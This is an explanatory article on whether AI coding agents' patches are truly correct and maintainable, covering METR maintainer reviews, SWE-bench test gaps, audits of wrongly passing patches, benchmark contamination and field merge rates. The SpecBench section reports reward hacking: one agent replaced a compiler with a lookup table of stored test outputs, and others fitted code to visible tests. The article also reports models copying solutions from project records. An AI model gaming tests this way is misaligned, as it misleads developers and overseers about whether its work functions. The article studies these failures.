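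But a developer in a real project doesn't know in advance which patches are good. The study sorted them using the tests from the human fix, and in real work those tests don't exist until somebody writes them. The developer would have to examine every patch, including the ones that don't work, so the relevant margin is closer to the 36 minutes for all 15. METR doesn't say whether its estimates include the time needed to read a patch and find its faults. Its staff could also find faults more easily because they had a finished human fix beside them. The human fixes changed more than 500 lines on average, so reading an agent's patch for a similar change could take much of the 36 minutes.

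The 2025 trial gives some evidence that checking an AI's work can take more time than the AI saves. According to the news report *Study finds AI tools made open source software developers 19 percent slower*, screen recordings of some of the developers showed that AI reduced the time they spent writing code, testing it and looking for information. This saved less time than they spent reviewing the AI's output, instructing it and waiting for it. The developers accepted less than 44% of its code without changes. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, writes in its summary of the trial that developers often reviewed, tested and modified code and then rejected it anyway. This evidence is indirect, because the developers mostly worked alongside tools such as the code editor Cursor and did not hand over whole issues to an agent.

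The first trial also tested the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now needed about 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers needed about 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks developers probably gained more than this, but it calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the gain. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks from the trial for that reason. Some also ran several agents at once, which reduces the time lost to waiting but makes the time per task hard to measure.

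Some participants in the second trial also told METR that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. If people leave those out when they use AI, part of any time saving comes from doing less work.

Better figures on repair may already exist. For its March 2026 study, METR asked maintainers to record how long each review took and how long they would need to write a proper patch themselves, but its article reports neither figure. METR suggests comparing how long agents and people take to reach a finished patch, which would directly measure the time saved.

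### The reasons that maintainers gave in March 2026

METR ranked the main reasons its maintainers gave for rejecting patches from least to most serious. The least serious was poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignores the project's standards. Next came failures with no recorded explanation, then breaking other code. The most serious was a failure of core function, meaning the patch did not fix the reported problem or had bugs of its own.

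METR shows the share of each reason in a chart and describes in words how the pattern changed from model to model.

| Model | METR's description of the change |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older version) | Starting point |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Many more patches pass, but maintainers also report more failures of core function |
| Claude Opus 4 | Maintainers accept hardly any more patches, but many that would have failed the tests now have only poor code quality |
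| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mostly better code quality |
| GPT-5 | Much weaker code quality than the Anthropic models |

Claude Opus 4 scored higher on the benchmark than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the number of patches that maintainers would merge stayed about the same. METR still counts this as substantial progress, because a patch that fixes the bug untidily is closer to being useful than one that doesn't fix it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on only three more issues than Claude Opus 4, but its code improved in ways that the reviewers noticed.

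GPT-5 is the clearest case of a difference that the benchmark misses. It passed the tests on 61 issues and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the maintainers objected to the quality of GPT-5's code much more often. This may reflect how OpenAI trained the model, or Epoch AI's harness may have suited some models better than others. About 60 patches per model and four reviewers are too few to assume that the difference holds for OpenAI's later models.

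Press reports gave different reasons for the rejections. The Decoder stressed that "a meaningful chunk" of them were for basic functional errors. LeadDev wrote that newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had largely moved past such errors and now struggled with quality. Both can be right, since The Decoder was describing all five models and LeadDev only the latest ones.

The shift towards complaints about quality is partly a result of recording one reason per patch. In August 2025, METR's staff could mark several faults on the same patch, and 10 of the 11 patches that failed the tests lacked both a working core function and adequate tests of their own. A reviewer who can give only one reason will probably name the most serious. If a later model's code works but is just as untidy, the main reason changes from core function to code quality, even though the quality is the same. The share of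 refusals for poor quality is therefore better read as a minimum for how often the code had quality problems.

The design also affects how often maintainers reported damage to other code. Simon Ritter of Azul, speaking to LeadDev, noted that maintainers rarely rejected patches for this reason and took it as a sign that test-passing patches work for the project. But the grader had already removed every patch that broke one of the older tests it runs, so reviewers saw only damage that those tests did not cover. Ritter allowed for this, adding that the refusals might point to insufficient tests.

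### Behaviour and upkeep

Some of the objections in the two studies are about how the code behaves when people use it. The rest are about its upkeep, meaning how easily people can check, understand and change it later.

| | August 2025, several faults per patch | March 2026, one main reason per patch |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Core function | Core function; breaks other code |
| Upkeep | Tests, documentation, formatting, other code quality | Code quality |

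If a patch behaves wrongly, the user who reported the bug still has it, or another user has a new one. If it works but is hard to maintain, the user may be satisfied, and any trouble falls to the maintainers later. A company that needs a script for one afternoon could reasonably ignore upkeep, but the maintainers of a library that will be used for ten years can't. Whether untidy code from agents does cause them trouble later is a separate question.

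In August, 12 of the 13 faults in test-passing patches concerned maintenance, which the tests don't check. This proportion can't be applied to the March results, which recorded only one reason for rejection per patch and did not count missing tests. But the March results do show that some patches passed the tests and still behaved incorrectly, especially those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The groups are not always clearly separate. The agent's `forEach` function returned the list it had worked on and skipped empty places in it, whereas the human version returned nothing and passed empty places on. Neither the issue text nor the tests covered these points, and METR's reviewer was unsure which behaviour was right and did not count either difference as a fault. A stdlib-js maintainer might have had a firm opinion, because users come to depend on details like these and they are hard to change later.

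### Refusals in live projects

Neither METR study could record the common objection that a project doesn't want the change at all. Both studies used only issues that the projects had already fixed, so nobody needed to ask whether the work was worth doing.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) manually sorted 600 rejected pull requests that agents had submitted to live projects. In 188 of them (31%), the problem was with the pull request as a whole, for example because somebody else had already submitted the same work or because the maintainers did not want the feature. In 133 (22%), the problem was the code itself, and 99 of these had failed the project's automatic builds or tests. For the other 34 of these, about 6% of the 600, the recorded objection was to something else about the code.

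This does not show that maintainers seldom mind poor code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* assigned each pull request to only one pattern, and a maintainer who sees a duplicate or a failed build has no reason to read further. Many maintainers also write nothing. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), most rejections were made without feedback or because of inactivity. Failed or missing tests accounted for only 4.1% of rejections and code style for 3.7%, but the total includes the rejections for which maintainers gave no technical reason.

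*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had labelled "slop", a dismissive word for careless AI output. Here too, maintainers had closed most of them without any comment or review. When they gave reasons, some objections concerned behaviour, such as a change that did not fix the underlying problem. Others concerned the work needed to review or maintain the change, for example because it was unreasonably large, insufficiently verified or of poor quality in a specific part of the code. A few maintainers refused because the work looked AI-written or because they oppose AI contributions on principle.

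METR made its reviewers give reasons for their decisions, which live projects mostly don't record. But its reviewers were paid to read every patch to the end, while a volunteer with hundreds of open pull requests may reject a patch long before finding out whether its code is correct or well written.

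## Can code pass the tests and still be wrong?

Yes, because a test checks only particular inputs, and code can handle those correctly but fail on others. Researchers who re-examined patches by pre-2026 agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified mostly found that 11% to 20% behaved wrongly. Working code can also fail tests. OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a successor benchmark are broken.

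### How wrong code gets through

Suppose a function must report whether a year is a leap year. Leap years are divisible by 4, but century years must also be divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. The project tests five years. One programmer writes `year % 4 == 0`, which checks only divisibility by 4. Another looks up the tests and writes `year in (2000, 2020, 2024)`.

| Year | Correct answer | `year % 4 == 0` | `year in (2000, 2020, 2024)` |
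|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 (tested) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2019 (tested) | No | No | No |
| 2020 (tested) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2023 (tested) | No | No | No |
| 2024 (tested) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1900 (not tested) | No | **Yes** | No |
| 2028 (not tested) | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Both functions pass all five tests and both are wrong. The tests include a century year, but the simple rule gives the right answer for that year. Measuring how much of the code the tests run would not reveal the problem, because every test runs the function's only line. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the same point about real projects in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, noting that a test can run a changed line without checking the behaviour that the change affects.

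This problem is older than language models. Since before 2015, researchers have built programs that repair bugs by trying edits until the tests pass. They call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests and "correct" only if it does what the software is supposed to do. Wu and colleagues describe an early audit of such repairs in which the patched program, a PHP interpreter, was also used in checking its own test results. Another early study found that novice programmers also wrote patches that passed the tests but failed in other cases.

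The tests in SWE-bench Verified have many gaps like the one for 1900. One Django task requires sending a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The human fix converts the password to text first. The original test uses only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 agent patches that left out the conversion passed. They would fail for anyone whose password was stored as a number.

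A patch can also fix a bug by disabling a check that the code still needs. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, wrongly gave an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. An agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error, but it also let through points that do have imaginary coordinates, and no test in the benchmark covered that case.

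Sometimes the project has a test that would catch the error, but the benchmark doesn't run it. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human pull request changed. In another Django task, an agent changed how the software encodes session data so that the existing decoding function could not read it. A test elsewhere in the project would have caught this.

### How many "solved" issues are wrong?

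The first audits were small. In 2024, Aleithan and colleagues read 251 patches that SWE-agent had produced with GPT-4. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), 12.75% of them passed the tests but were incorrect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a broader figure from a 2024 screening, in which about 31% of one agent's successes had passed weak tests.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, took 877 passing patches from three agents, ran every test the projects had, and found that 7.8% of the patches broke something. They then had a language model write tests that pass with the human fix and fail with the agent's patch, or the reverse. They found such a test for 29.6% of the patches.

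A patch can differ from the human fix and still be correct, so the researchers examined 77 of the patches that differed. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51, often because the issue text did not make clear what the code should do. Extrapolating from the 22 wrong patches puts the total share of wrong patches at about 11%. If all 51 undecided patches were also wrong, the total would be about 31%.

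The largest audit, the preprint *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, March 2026), covers 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the benchmark's leaderboard at the end of 2025. A language model first wrote new tests for code near each change. It then wrote deliberately faulty versions of the human fix that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

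Extra tests can be unfair too. The researchers inspected their own tests, found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the human fix, and corrected those tests. Leaving out those 53 tasks lowers the share of rejected patches to about 15%. The researchers also analysed 100 of the rejected patches by hand. The logic was wrong in 47, and 35 handled the main case but missed others, as the leap-year check `year % 4 == 0` does.

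An earlier audit, *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), shows how much the number of wrong patches found depends on the search method. Its generated tests reject only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. *UTBoost* also found errors in the program that reads the test results, which sometimes misread results that ran over two lines and once treated a comment, "Regression for #9362", as the name of a test. Fixing the program exposed 79 more wrong patches that the benchmark had recorded as passes.

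| Audit | Passing patches re-examined | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues, by hand | 251 from one agent | 12.75% |
| Wang and colleagues, the projects' own tests | 877 from three agents | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, with generated tests and inspection | The same 877 | About 11%, or 31% if all undecided patches were wrong |
| *UTBoost*, generated tests | 11,041 from 30 agents | 1.0% |
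| *SWE-ABS*, generated tests | The same 11,041 | 19.8%, or 15.2% without the 53 tasks |

The rows should not be averaged, because the agents and the definitions of "wrong" differ. Most of the figures are better read as minimums, since a patch that passes the new tests may still fail on an untested input. They are also lower than the share of patches that METR's maintainers rejected, as expected, since maintainers also object to code that works.

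Harder benchmarks don't necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with larger changes in several programming languages, the strengthened tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

### Code fitted to the visible tests

An agent working on SWE-bench never sees the grading tests, so it can't write the leap-year function that lists the tested years. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents can see the tests and keep working until they pass, as is often the case in ordinary development.

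In each of the 30 tasks, an agent builds a whole program, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and some visible tests, 59 per task on average, each of which checks one feature by itself. The held-out tests, 93 per task on average, combine those features. The specification requires the combinations to work, and a reference program passes both sets. The gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the held-out tests.

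The agents included OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test, but Claude Code's pass rate on the held-out tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower.

Part of the gap comes from features that work separately but not together. In one task, the agent builds a database that answers SQL queries. The visible tests check individually that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. One agent wrote separate code for each operation and passed every visible test, but only 35% of the held-out tests. When a query joined employees to departments and then grouped the result by department, the grouping code could not find the column the join had added.

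The most extreme case was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" computed a fingerprint of each program it received, looked up the fingerprint in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

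Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the run chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Zhao and colleagues call the difference a "reward hacking gap", where reward hacking means pursuing a high score in ways that defeat its purpose. Despite the name, deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures came from features that didn't work together or from missed edge cases, and sometimes the agent couldn't do the harder part. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible ones, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database but grew by 25 points on the C compiler.

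Larger programs had larger gaps. No task under 10,000 lines had a gap above 21 points, while some over 25,000 lines had gaps of up to 100 points. The gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. These numbers do not apply to repairs as short as those in METR's March study.

Human supervision does not remove the problem if the tests miss a kind of error. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human supervision that passes all of a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all the failures were on invalid programs, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. A compiler should reject these, but the standard collection checks only that valid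 programs run correctly, so nothing in development had penalised the compiler for accepting them.

### Tests that reject correct work

Some tests require more than the task description does. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description.

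The most common fault, in 35.5% of the 138, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the human author chose and the description never mentions. An agent that solved the problem but gave the function another name would fail before the tests ran.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One SymPy pull request fixed three bugs in a root-finding function, and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two.

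The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The full share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems, but faults of this kind are less likely in problems that o3 solved reliably.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and withdrew the recommendation five months later. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which agents and human engineers then reviewed separately. The agents' review, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent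 audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

OpenAI's categories of broken tasks include three that make good work fail, which are overly strict tests, descriptions that omit requirements and misleading descriptions. They also include tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. In the agents' review, the figure was 4.1%.

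Given the scores, models must have passed some broken tasks. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. If 200 are broken, the minimum is 56. Weak tests could account for some of these passes. Models may also have guessed what the hidden tests required, or already known it.

Stricter tests are not a simple remedy, because they can reject correct code and still accept wrong code. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 combinations of model and harness write tests for 619 tasks, then ran those tests on 82,579 patches that had already passed or failed the official tests. The tests by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.6% of the patches that had failed but accepted only 50.2% of those that had passed. The tests by Claude Opus 4.8 were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of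 the failed patches and accepting 76.5% of the passing ones.

One of GPT-5.6 Sol's tests was for a bug that kept the web server Caddy from starting when a user listed several network addresses in one setting. Unlike the official tests, it did not check the order of the addresses. It also required an error message when the setting was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests require. As a result, it accepted one patch that the official tests reject and rejected another that they accept.

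Even the best combination judged every patch correctly, and also recognised the original bug and its human fix, on only 9.2% of tasks. This is a strict criterion, since each task has about 130 patches and one wrong verdict fails the task. A patch counts as "good" here if it passes the official tests and "bad" if it fails them. Lu and colleagues screened out tasks with poor official tests, but errors in the remaining tests may still cause some of the disagreements.

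### Tasks that models have already seen

Contamination means a model's training data included a benchmark's tasks or their solutions. This is likely with SWE-bench because its projects are public and developers train models on public code. In its February audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that Django had introduced a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

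OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a code comment word for word. This shows that the models had seen those tasks, but not how often they rely on memory when solving an issue, and OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination adds to a score. *What's in a Benchmark?* describes a separate study in which models such as o3-mini did worse on issues from outside SWE-bench. That would be expected if memory helps, but the outside issues may also have been harder.

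A memorised fix is different from the wrong code in the audits above. If a model recites the human patch, the code is correct and a maintainer might well merge it. The pass is correct, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do on a new issue. Wu and colleagues therefore treat contamination and overfitting to tests as separate problems that need separate evidence.

Solutions can also reach an agent while it works. The 2024 screening described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* found that in about 33% of the agent's successes, the solution was in material the agent was allowed to read. Grosse's report of the username bug, for example, suggests the repair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from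 the projects' records of past changes. Testing a model on issues newer than its training data does not prevent this kind of leak.

### Too high and too low at once

If a benchmark score is meant to estimate the share of new issues that an agent would solve correctly, each fault tends to bias the score in one direction, either too high or too low.

| Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Tests miss inputs or combinations of features | Too high |
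| The benchmark leaves out some of the project's tests | Too high |
| Code fits the visible tests and nothing else | Too high |
| The model saw the task in training, or finds the solution while working | Too high |
| Tests demand one particular implementation | Too low |
| Tests check requirements that the description omits or contradicts | Too low |

All of these can affect the same benchmark, because each task has its own tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the corrections for weak tests and for unfair ones could nearly cancel out. The top agent's score of 78.8% represents 394 solved issues, but strengthened tests rejected 83 of those solutions. OpenAI found 82 issues with faulty tests or descriptions. If the agent had failed all 82 for that reason alone, making both corrections would change 165 of the 500 verdicts but leave the score at 78.6%.

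That is the extreme case. An agent can write a bad patch for a task that also has an unfair test, and the agent probably passed some of the 82 tasks. METR's maintainers found a wrongly failed patch on only 1 of 27 issues. On this evidence, weak tests distort SWE-bench Verified scores more than unfair tests do, and contamination raises the scores further.

How common each error is remains uncertain, partly because of how the researchers chose what to audit. Wang and colleagues and *SWE-ABS* audited patches that had passed, so they could find only wrong passes. OpenAI's February audit covered problems that a model often failed, where unfair tests are easiest to find. Neither approach measures both errors on a random sample of patches.

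The errors also differ between models. A model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` passes a test that a more capable model without that memory would fail, so contamination can hide that a test is unfair and reverse the ranking of two models. Weak tests also change rankings. When *SWE-ABS* strengthened them, all 30 agents on the leaderboard changed position.

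## What becomes of agents' code after it is accepted?

Unlike hidden tests or blind review, real projects show whether people merge agents' code and what happens to it afterwards. In most studies of public pull requests from before August 2025, projects merged about 40% to 75% of agents' submissions. Once merged, agents' code did not clearly need more bug fixes than human code, and people did not clearly change it sooner. The results are worse when agents keep building on their own work. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), which tests this, the code became more repetitive in about three-quarters of the runs.

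### Do real projects merge it?

Most studies draw on AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened on GitHub. According to *VeeReview* (2026), the dataset holds 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 projects. The data ends on 1 August 2025, so its merge rates describe models from mid-2025 or earlier. Researchers usually use only the 33,596 pull requests in projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity).

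*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) examined 438 pull requests meant to reorganise Python code without changing what it does. Projects had merged 322 of them (73.5%) and closed 84 without merging them. The other 32 were apparently still open, so projects had merged 79% of those they had decided on.

Other selections from the same data give lower rates. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) starts from bug fixes in Python projects. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counts closed pull requests of every kind in projects with at least 500 stars. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* covers security-related changes, and *Merged, Not Measured* covers fixes for slow code in projects that had received pull requests from both agents and people.

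| Agents' pull requests | Number | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Python refactoring | 438 | 73.5% |
| Python bug fixes | 1,802 | 67% |
| All kinds, closed only, 500 or more stars | 11,048 | 61% |
| Security-related | 675 | 52% |
| Fixes for slow code, closed only | Up to 247 | 40% |

The acceptance rate also depends on the agent and on which pull requests researchers count. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives averages of 83% for Codex and 45% for Copilot. But *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives 68% for Copilot, probably because it counts only closed pull requests that someone other than the author had reviewed or commented on.

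Codex wrote most of the changes in many of these samples, including 321 of the 438 refactoring changes. *The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) covers 4,762 pull requests that popular Python projects had merged or closed without comment. Codex wrote 4,557 of them, and projects merged 95.7% of those. A merge rate for "agents" can therefore be largely a rate for people who use Codex and merge its work without discussion.

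### Why is the rate so much higher than in blind review?

METR's maintainers accepted only 39% of the patches that passed the tests, or 23 for every 100 issues attempted. Merge rates in the field are two or three times as high, but they measure something else, so they don't contradict this.

Public data on merge rates includes only the patches that people chose to submit. Suppose a developer gives an agent 100 tasks, and 33 of the patches are good enough to merge, which is METR's estimate after adjusting for strict reviewers. The developer reads them all, discards 56, and opens pull requests for the other 44, including all 33 good ones. If the project merges those 33, the public data will show a merge rate of 75%, even though two-thirds of the agent's attempts were unusable.

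People also revise agents' work before merging it, whereas METR's agents had one attempt. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 26% of the comments people left on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. People also wrote some of the merged code that is attributed to agents. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes a check of 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. In 22% of them, both an agent and a person had made substantive changes, and in another 6% a person had made all the substantive changes.

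METR's reviewers also judged patches by the standards of mature libraries, whereas in the field, the person who merges a change may be the one who asked the agent for it, and may not need the code to meet anyone else's standards. Of the 322 refactoring changes that projects merged, 129 introduced new warnings from the code checker Pylint, mostly about conventions such as line length.

A merge doesn't always mean that a person reviewed the code. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found recorded reviews on 71% of the agents' pull requests, but in 58% of those cases all the reviewers were agents. So about 30% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded human review, although maintainers may read code without leaving a comment. These figures may be out of date, since *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026)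 reports that the share of agents' pull requests with no review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the share of about 14% for people's pull requests.

Comparing agents and people in the same projects removes some of these differences. In *Merged, Not Measured*, projects merged 40% of agents' closed pull requests meant to fix slow code and 79% of people's. The gap arises before approval. In a larger set of 1,059 agent and 953 human pull requests, someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' and 53% of the humans', and projects then merged about 95% of the approved pull requests from each group.

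But people often merge their own pull requests. The rates for merges by someone other than the author were 39% for agents and 35% for humans, too close to show a difference. That comparison may also be biased, because Copilot and Devin submit their work from bot accounts, so a developer who asks one of them for a change and then merges it could count as someone other than the author. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study that avoids much of this problem by comparing pull requests from the same people in the same projects. Projects merged those created with Claude Code less often than those the people had written themselves.

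### Is human acceptance a sound standard?

If maintainers mainly judged the code, the changes they merge should look better than the changes they refuse. Hasan and colleagues tested this on their 4,762 pull requests without comments. They measured each project before and after the change using Pylint, a scanner for security weaknesses, and a program that measures complexity by counting branching paths in the code. For refused pull requests, they merged the change into a copy of the project to see what effect it would have had.

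About 37% of the pull requests made the code more complex, and 31% increased the number of Pylint issues. Fewer than 2% changed the number of security weaknesses. Hasan and colleagues concluded that merged and rejected changes were too similar for these measures to explain the decisions.

That conclusion is slightly too strong for the Pylint results. Among Codex's pull requests, 46.6% of the refused ones added Pylint issues, compared with 29.8% of the merged ones. With nearly 200 refused pull requests, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Still, knowing whether a change added issues barely helps predict the decision. By the same figures, projects merged about 93% of the Codex changes that added issues and about 97% of those that did not.

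The decisions weren't necessarily arbitrary, because none of the programs can detect that a change duplicates another one, solves the wrong problem or adds an unwanted feature. A rejection is also weak evidence that the agent failed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an analysis in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected clear failures by the agent.

Reviewers also treat the same kind of change differently depending on who they think wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Respondents rated how likely they would be to accept human-written and AI-written versions of eight kinds of change without further explanation, assuming that the automatic checks had passed. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

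| Kind of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring with no change in behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Concurrency (code that runs several tasks at once) | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login and other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

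The largest drop was for refactoring, where a reviewer has to trust that nothing else has changed and the checks may not catch it if something has. For concurrency and security, few respondents would accept anybody's change without an explanation. New and veteran reviewers did not measurably differ in how much they marked down AI-written changes.

These gaps are probably larger than the effect of authorship alone. The question about AI-written code always came second and asked about additional *human* explanation, so the researchers call the differences upper bounds. Only 19.7% of survey respondents said they would probably accept an AI-written refactoring without explanation, yet projects merged 73.5% of the refactoring changes in AIDev. Both can be true if the people merging those changes had often requested them, or had received an explanation first.

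Some conditions that reviewers set have little to do with code quality. Before starting to review an AI-written pull request, 41.8% of respondents wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19.2% said they applied the same criteria regardless of the author. A maintainer who rejects a correct patch because nobody will look after it may be making a good decision for the project, but the rejection is then poor evidence about the patch's quality.

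Pull requests that maintainers call "slop" are the extreme case. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, from November 2026, found 1,786 of them in 76 of the 10,000 popular projects it searched. Projects had merged 11 of them, or 0.6%, and half of those they refused were closed within about six and a half hours. A low merge rate was almost inevitable because the researchers searched for titles and labels containing words such as "slop", which maintainers use mainly for work they are turning away. The 0.6% therefore doesn't show how good agents' code usually is.

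Maintainers closed or marked 439 of these 1,779 pull requests without giving a reason. That is about a quarter, although the study describes it as most of them. Two projects, the machine-learning library Transformers and the command-line toolkit Click, accounted for 339 of the 439. In another 117 cases, the maintainer's only reason was that the change looked AI-generated. The typical one was small, changing 37 lines in two files, so its size alone would not have made it stand out.

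A maintainer's silence doesn't prove poor judgment. The researchers suggest it may come from fatigue or a policy of not replying to such submissions. But nobody can tell how good a patch was from an unexplained refusal, so METR's blind review is better than field data for measuring code quality. Field data is still needed to find out what happens to accepted code over the following months.

### Does merged code cause more trouble later?

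Cynthia and colleagues checked whether 1,210 bug fixes written by agents and merged into Python projects had introduced new problems. They ran SonarQube, a program that scans code for bugs, security risks and "code smells" (patterns that make code harder to maintain), on each project before and after the merge.

Of the 1,210 fixes by agents, 190 (16%) introduced at least one quality issue, though the paper says agents' fixes do this "frequently". SonarQube found 1,190 new issues, of which 1,059 were code smells, most often text repeated in several places instead of stored once. A single pull request by Cursor accounted for 233 of them. SonarQube estimates that resolving all the issues would take about 145 hours, or seven minutes per fix.

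Only 48 of the issues were bugs, but SonarQube put 41 of those in its most serious category. The most common, with 23 cases, was calling a function with the wrong number of arguments. This makes a Python program stop with an error when it reaches that line, so a developer who had run the line would have noticed.

The study doesn't compare agents' code with human fixes, so it can't show whether it is worse than what people would have written. SonarQube also detects only general patterns, so a fix that handles one case of the reported bug but misses another, as many did in the audits of SWE-bench, could pass the scan without a warning.

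Researchers also measure how long merged code lasts before somebody changes it. Some studies found that projects change agents' code sooner than human code, while others found that it lasts about as long or longer. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab investigated how much of this disagreement comes from the way researchers measure. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests, about half by agents and half by people, in 215 projects. The code was merged by August 2025, and they tracked it until the end of that year.

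Their main measure is the hazard ratio, which compares how likely an agent's line and a human's line are to change at any given moment after the merge. A ratio below 1 means agents' lines tend to last longer, and a ratio above 1 means they tend to change sooner. In an earlier analysis of the same data, the researchers compared code within the same projects and gave each pull request equal weight. The ratio was 0.83, and 28.0% of the agents' lines had changed by the end of 2025, compared with 34.5% of the human lines.

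The new study repeated the comparison in 88 ways, varying defensible choices that other researchers had made. It kept Devin separate because developers hand Devin whole tasks but supervise the other four agents more closely.

| Agents | Lasts longer than human code | No clear difference | Changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Devin | 1 | 40 | 3 |

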